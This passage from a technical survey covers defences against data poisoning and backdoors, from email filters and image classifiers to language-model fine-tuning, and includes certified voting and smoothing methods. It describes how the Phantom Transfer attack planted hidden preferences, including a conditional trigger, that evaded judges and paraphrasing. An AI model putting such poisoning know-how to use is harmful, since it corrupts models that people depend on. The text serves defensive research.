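Suppose a company is training an email filter, and the 500 labelled emails that contain a certain forty-character string are all legitimate. The string may come from a supplier's accounting software, in which case it is a good sign of real mail and the filter should learn it. Or a fraudster may have planted all 500 emails so that the filter will later accept a fake invoice containing the string. The emails and labels could be identical in both cases, so the company cannot determine which is true by examining them. Removing the string's influence may make the filter less accurate, but keeping it may let the fake invoice through.

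*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj et al., 2023) generalises this argument. It shows that, without assumptions about the structure of the clean data, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so no method can detect backdoors in general. The reasoning resembles the case of the invoice and the bank notice, where two different truths produced the same dataset. Many defences treat planted examples as outliers, but genuine data also contains outliers, and an attacker can plant examples that aren't outliers.

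Every defence that works must therefore rely on an assumption, stated or not. Decoupled training assumes that a network trained without labels will group poisoned images by their real content. Adaptive splitting assumes that networks learn triggers faster than hard clean images. The poisoned detector assumes that the trigger is among the first things a network learns. Khaddaj and colleagues explicitly assumed that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data, and built a detection method with guarantees that hold when this is true.

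These assumptions are plausible for a bright patch in the corner of a photograph, since an attacker wants a trigger that works reliably from few examples. They are less plausible if the attacker controls a large share of the data and can use a weaker trigger. They can also fail without any attacker. For example, a newsletter's standard footer is easy to learn, occurs in many emails and predicts their label perfectly, so the poisoned detector might flag the newsletters. Discarding their labels does little harm if the filter guesses them correctly from the rest of the text.

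### Filtering and rewriting text

In fine-tuning data for a language model, each example pairs a prompt with an answer, which serves as the label. A defender can remove suspicious examples, or keep the prompt and rewrite the answer. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 such defences against data that gave a model a hidden liking for a chosen target: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The examples looked like ordinary short answers to ordinary questions.

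Draganov and colleagues gave some of the defences unrealistic advantages. One gave a language-model judge the target and an exact description of the attack. Another trained a classifier on poisoned examples from the same four targets. A third used a different language model to paraphrase every answer. Others compared word frequencies with those in clean data, or looked for odd clusters in numerical representations of the text.

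After fine-tuning each model, the researchers asked it 50 versions of a question about its favourite person, country or religion and counted how often it named the target. Models trained on clean data almost never named it. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1 mini, in percent. In the control, the researchers removed a random tenth of the data.

| Target | Control | Informed judge | Informed classifier | Every answer paraphrased |
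|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 34 | 32 |
| Reagan | 78 | 68 | 56 | 24 |
| Stalin | 59 | 55 | 0 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 36 | 52 |

Only the classifier eliminated the behaviour, and only for Stalin. Paraphrasing weakened it most consistently, but the model trained on paraphrased answers named the United Kingdom more often than the control did. On the larger GPT-4.1, paraphrasing reduced mentions of Stalin from 33% to 8%, but mentions of the United Kingdom only from 50% to 44%. With 50 questions per model, small differences may be due to chance.

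The judge failed because it couldn't recognise the poison. Even with a full description of the attack, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge that wasn't told about the attack flagged 0.1% to 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. If half of a dataset were poisoned and these rates held, removing the examples that judge flagged would slightly increase the poisoned share. This kind of filter can work on other datasets, since language-model judges found every planted example in five other poisoned datasets.

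The main experiments were a hard test for filtering because every example was poisoned. Removing even 90% of a dataset would leave the poisoned share at 100%, and the strength of this attack depended on that share rather than the number of poisoned examples. With 40% poisoned, a dataset of 5,000 examples worked about as well as one of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found that the number mattered instead for backdoors with a rare trigger, possibly because clean examples can weaken a general liking for a country but not a response to a phrase they never contain.

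Draganov and colleagues also produced a conditional version, in which models favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Only half of that dataset was poisoned, and the behaviour persisted despite both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing isn't fully equivalent to discarding a label, because the new answer repeats the content of the old one. If the hidden preference lies partly in what the answers mention, rewording them will leave that part in place. Keeping only the prompts and having a trusted model answer them would come closer to what the image defences do. But it would also discard whatever the original answers were meant to teach, and it assumes the trusted model is clean.

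### Looking beyond the examples

Draganov and colleagues suggest adding checks that don't depend on judging single examples, such as examining the trained model. When they asked models directly about their preferences, a second language model flagged a problem in 100% of evaluations of the ordinary attack, against 30% for a clean model. An automated auditing tool that questions a model over several turns found little difference between the attacked and clean models. Direct questions were much less effective on the conditional version, since an auditor who doesn't know the condition may never trigger the behaviour. They therefore also recommend methods that look inside the model, such as comparing its activations before and after fine-tuning.

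They also recommend auditing the whole dataset and recording provenance, meaning where each example came from. Their experiments didn't test provenance, but it follows from Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that it can add useful information, because two datasets with identical emails and labels can still differ in who supplied them. If all 500 emails with the forty-character string came from the supplier's verified account, the string is probably genuine. If they came from 500 new accounts created in the same week, the company has a reason to suspect them that it couldn't have found by analysing the text.

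Provenance records also let the company undo damage. Once it finds one bad email, it can remove everything from the same source and retrain, without having to recognise the other planted emails. The records help less when an attacker has taken over a trusted account or spread the planted emails over many sources that otherwise send genuine mail.

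## Which defences come with a proof?

The backdoor defences described so far work only if the trigger behaves as their designers assumed, for example if a network learns it quickly. A certificate replaces such assumptions with a limit on the size of the attack. It guarantees that no attack making up to a stated number of changes to the training data could have changed a particular prediction, even if the attacker knew the data, the learning algorithm and the email being classified.

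A certificate guarantees that a given amount of poisoning would not change the prediction for a particular input, which a bound on average error does not. The prediction may still be wrong. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* gives the example of a learner that always answers "no", whatever its training data. Its predictions are certified against unlimited poisoning, but it is wrong about every input whose true answer is "yes". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate against at least a given amount of poisoning.

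### Split the data and vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training data into k separate parts, trained one model on each, and took the most common answer. The part an example goes to must depend only on the example itself, so that adding or removing one example never moves another to a different part. For images, they summed the pixel values and used the remainder after dividing by k. Training must also be repeatable, so they sorted the examples in each part and fixed the random seed.

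Under these conditions, one added or removed example affects one part and therefore at most one vote. A vote that switches from the winner to the runner-up reduces the lead by two. The prediction therefore stays the same for up to

(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) / 2

changes, rounded down, where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

Suppose 250 models sort the company's mail into folders. For one email, 160 choose "invoices", 40 choose "newsletters" and the remaining 50 are spread over other folders. If 60 models switch from "invoices" to "newsletters", both folders have 100 votes. The certificate is 60 if ties go to "invoices" and 59 if they don't. Altering a training email counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, because the new version may belong to a different part. A certificate of 60 therefore covers 30 altered emails.

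The company can calculate this certificate from the poisoned data alone. If the certificate is 60, every dataset within 60 changes of the poisoned one gives the same answer, and that includes the clean dataset if the attacker made no more than 60 changes. The same reasoning covers backdoors, because the company can compute the certificate for an email that contains the trigger. If the number of changes the attacker made is within that certificate, the email gets the same answer as it would after clean training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this stops a backdoor as long as the trigger alone does not fool models trained on clean data.

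A certificate does not protect against the careless staff's 500 wrong newsletter labels. These would be scattered over all 250 parts, about two in each, and most of the models might learn that newsletters are spam. If the models voted 240 to 10 for spam, the certificate would guarantee that about 115 changes to the training data could not overturn this mistake. It would still be valid, because 500 wrong labels are far more than it covers.

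The method also reduces accuracy. A certificate can't exceed half the number of models, and using more models leaves less data for each. With 250 models, each gets 40 of the company's 10,000 labelled emails. When Levine and Feizi split CIFAR-10 into 250 parts of about 200 images, the average model was right 35% of the time and the vote 56% of the time.

### If the attacker can change only labels

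If only the labels are in doubt, every model can use all the inputs. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version first learns features from the whole dataset without labels, then trains a simple classifier for each part using these features and that part's labels. Changing a label doesn't move the example to another part, so each flipped label affects only one classifier's vote and counts as one change.

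The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). The median certificate is the attack size at which certified accuracy is 50%. Attack size is the number of additions and removals in the first version and the number of flipped labels in the second.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy, any change | Median certificate, any change | Accuracy, labels only | Median certificate, labels only |
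|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 | 95.6% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 | 93.9% | 645 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 89.2% | 20 | 97.1% | 25 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 55.9% | 4 | 96.8% | 50 |

Protection against arbitrary changes greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 50-model version is about 25 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks in the backdoor experiments, which reached about 95%, and its median certificate covers nine changes in 50,000 images. If only labels can change, 1,000 models tolerate 392 flips, or 0.8% of the labels, with 89% accuracy. This improvement comes from shared features, which raise the average model's accuracy from 35% to 86% when 250 models are used.

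But the proof for the semi-supervised version fails if the attacker can also change or add inputs. All the models use features learned from every input, so a single planted image could in principle change every vote, and the certificate falls from 124 to zero. The proof then no longer rules out an attack with one image, though a real attack might need more. Clean inputs are a strong assumption, since Carlini's attack and the backdoors planted through unlabelled images needed only 50 to 100 images on CIFAR-10.

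The company could instead learn the features from a separate source that the attacker can't reach. Each labelled email would again affect only its own part, and the certificate would cover changes to both emails and labels. It would not cover a backdoor already in the features.

When unlabelled data almost separates the classes by itself, a classifier can be certified against many flipped labels. Levine and Feizi grouped the MNIST images of "1" and "7" into two clusters without using labels. Each of the 13,007 labels then had one vote on which cluster was which digit. The classifier was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified to stay correct with up to 5,952 labels flipped, almost 46% of the total. An attacker can't take over one cluster by flipping a few labels, because the labels in each cluster also count as evidence about the other.

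### Adding noise to the labels

Randomised smoothing is an older way to certify predictions against flipped labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues applied it in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). In principle, the learner makes many copies of the dataset, flips each label in each copy with a fixed probability q, trains a classifier on every copy and takes the consensus. Because the labels are already randomly flipped, a small number of deliberate flips has little effect on the consensus.

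A rough calculation shows why. With two classes, one deliberate flip changes the probability of any particular noisy copy by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. At q = 0.4, the factor is 1.5. If only 1% of the noisy copies lead to the answer "legitimate", then r deliberate flips can raise that share to at most

1% × 1.5^r

which stays below one half for up to nine flips. At q = 0.49, the same argument covers 97 flips. However, more noise also makes the labels harder to learn from, so the classifiers may no longer agree so strongly. An exact calculation gives larger certificates than this bound, but the conflict between noise and accuracy remains.

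Rosenfeld and colleagues applied smoothing to linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the consensus without training on each copy. According to Levine and Feizi, smoothing had a median certificate of 175 flips on CIFAR-10, compared with 392 for voting. On MNIST, smoothing had an accuracy below 60% and a median certificate below 200 flips.

Smoothing can also cover attacks that voting-based defences model poorly. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, draw random subsets of the training data and add noise to the training inputs, the labels and the test input. They separately limit how many examples the attacker can alter, how much each can change, and how much the test input can change. Because the last limit covers small triggers, their guarantee doesn't require the trigger to be harmless to a clean model.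 It does assume that the attacker only replaces training examples and doesn't add or delete any.

### Getting more from the same votes

The basic voting certificate doesn't use much of what the models have learned. In the folder example, 50 models voted for neither of the two leading folders. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second round in which every model votes for whichever of the two leaders it scores higher. If 40 of those 50 models score "invoices" higher, the vote becomes 200 to 50, and the certificate could rise from 60 to as much as 75. It may be lower because the proof must also account for an attacker who changes which folders reach the second round.

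Another extension, Finite Aggregation, trains the models on overlapping subsets. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reports that this raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 images by at most about four percentage points. Voting also works for networks of connected items, such as a record of who emails whom. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) assigns each connection and each label to exactly one part, so poisoning one connection or label can again change only one vote.

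All of these methods assume that one bad example can change a model's vote, which is very pessimistic for a model trained on thousands of examples. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labels must be flipped to move each model's vote to each class. They then find the combination of vote changes that would change the overall result with the fewest flipped labels.

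One proof against flipped labels uses a mathematical description of infinitely wide neural networks. With strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model fits its labels, such a network's prediction is in effect a vote of the training labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the test input. In a task with two classes, the attacker's best plan is to flip the labels that contribute most to the current answer until the answer changes. Counting these flips gives an exact certificate, since no smaller number of flips can change the answer.

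On CIFAR-10, this method certified a median of 219 flips with 10 models, but 173 with 1,000. On MNIST, the medians were 356 with 12 models and 82 with 1,200. These medians cover only correctly classified images, so they aren't directly comparable with those of Levine and Feizi. A single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 labels kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, whereas a vote of 1,000 models can't certify more than 500 under the old assumption.

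These results suggest there is less need for large numbers of models, but the certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. The certificates also use features learned from the unlabelled images, so they depend on clean inputs, as Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version does.

One option for ordinary networks is to bound how far poisoned data could move the parameters during training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents this approach as complementary to voting. Mohgaonkar and colleagues say that existing bounds of this kind are very loose and can become meaningless after a few training steps, especially with many classes.

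### Certifying that an answer is correct

*Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* defines a stronger guarantee. For each email x, the learner outputs a label and a level η. The label must be correct if one of the candidate rules is perfect and the attacker corrupted at most a share η of the training data. The attacker may choose which examples to corrupt and may know x in advance. If the learner can't guarantee anything, it abstains.

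The method uses the fact that a perfect rule disagrees only with corrupted examples. If every candidate with a disagreement rate of at most η gives x the same label, that label must be right. The inputs on which these candidates all agree form the agreement region.

Suppose the best filter that blocks a certain email disagrees with 120 of the 10,000 training labels, and the best filter that passes it disagrees with 700. If the attacker corrupted at most 699 examples, no filter that passes the email can be perfect, so the email is spam. The learner finds the two figures by running empirical risk minimisation twice, each time adding 10,001 copies of the email to the data. The copies are labelled "spam" in one run and "legitimate" in the other, which forces the chosen filter to give that answer.

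No learner can guarantee more. Suppose a candidate rule differs from the perfect rule on at most a share 2η of the clean sample. As in the proof for nasty noise, an attacker can make the two rules fit equally well, so the learner must abstain wherever they disagree. In the example of the invoice and the bank notice, a learner can guarantee its answers about bank notices only while η is below 2.5%, but it can guarantee its answers about invoices at higher rates because both filters pass them.

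The size of the agreement region depends on the candidates. For halfspaces through the origin with d features and inputs spread evenly over a ball, the learner can be certain about at least a share

1 − π√d × (2η + ε)

of inputs, where ε shrinks as the sample grows. With nine features, 1% poisoning and ε = 0.1%, this is about 80%. Above about 230 features, the formula guarantees nothing. A set of candidates that can memorise any labels, as large neural networks can, has no agreement on new inputs at all, because changing the label of a new email costs no extra disagreements.

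Empirical risk minimisation can be impractical even for halfspaces, but a fast method exists for malicious noise when the inputs follow an isotropic log-concave distribution. It uses the algorithm of Awasthi, Balcan and Long to find a halfspace with a clean error of order η. The true boundary must then lie at a small angle to the learned one. Inputs far enough from the learned boundary are on the same side of both, so the learner can guarantee their labels. It abstains on the rest, a share of order √d × η, ignoring logarithmic factors. An attacker can still force it to abstain on a chosen email, which may delay an important message.

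### The lethal dose conjecture

In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to classify an input accurately, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. They assumed an attacker who knows the clean distribution and can both add and remove examples.

The argument compares two possible labelling rules that disagree on the input. Suppose their distributions of labelled examples differ by a share δ. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/δ clean examples to tell the rules apart, while an attacker can make one look like the other by changing about δN of the N training examples. Bank notices make up 5% of the mail, so a learner sees one in about every 20 emails. A set of 10,000 emails contains about 500 of them, and relabelling 250 is enough to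 hide the right answer.

Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture in three settings:

- With perfect features, each of k classes forms one recognisable group, and the learner only has to name the groups. Here n is of order k.
- With m unrelated inputs, each label must be memorised separately, and n is of order m.
- With k classes that follow normal distributions of equal spread, n is of order k/Δ, where Δ is small if the input is almost as close to another class's centre as to its own.

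In general it remains unproven. The limit applies to each input separately, so rare or borderline inputs tolerate less poison than common ones.

If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting is as good as any defence, up to a constant factor. Each part needs about n examples for its model to usually be right, which allows about N/n models and a certificate proportional to that number. For the bank notices, a part of 60 emails would contain at least one notice about 95% of the time. The 10,000 emails would make about 166 parts and give a certificate of about 75 changes. Relabelling 250 notices counts as 500 changes, so the constant factor in this case is about seven.

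The conjecture also suggests that a defence can withstand more poison if its models learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues tested this by training the models with stronger image distortions. On CIFAR-10, each model then needed about half as much data for the same accuracy, so the same dataset could support twice as many models. The number of tolerated changes roughly doubled at similar certified accuracy, and on GTSRB it more than tripled.

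Features learned from unlabelled data reduce n in the same way, which is why the semi-supervised version has large certificates. But even perfect features can't reduce n much below the number of classes.

### Certificates for language models

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token affects all the later ones, so a certificate for the tenth token is useless if an attacker could have changed the first. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) let an ensemble vote on each token in turn and use the smallest of the tokens' certificates for the whole answer.

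Many changes to an answer, such as a different opening word, are harmless. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish stability, which means that an attack can't change the answer, from validity, which means that it can't produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to certify. If 250 models cast 160 votes for one token, 40 for the runner-up and 10 for a harmful token, an attacker can change the result by switching about 60 votes, but has to switch about 75 to make the harmful token win.

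The largest experiment used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing among software tools. The dataset was divided into 500 parts of 100 examples, and a copy of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, was fine-tuned on each. The ensemble of 500 models chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to make at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the dataset, to produce a different valid tool call. Running all 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

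Longer answers were much harder to certify. Ghitu and Wicker divided a set of human preferences between chatbot answers into 20 parts and used them to tune three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. With plain voting, they could certify an average of about six tokens at the start of an answer against one change, and at most half a token against nine. A run-off raised these averages to about eight and about one. For a specified unsafe answer, the certified length was 20 to 25 tokens against one change and 8 to 9 against nine.

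The same ensembles also resisted a real attack on 10% of the preference data, far more than any of these certificates covers. In the worst case for a single model, the ensemble cut the attack's success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. This result is encouraging but doesn't guarantee resistance to a different attack.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. If the original model contains a backdoor, all 500 copies start with it and may vote for the attacker's answer. Certifying pretraining by the same method would mean pretraining every model separately on its own share of the text. Since a certificate can't exceed half the number of models, covering the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would take at least 500 pretrained models.
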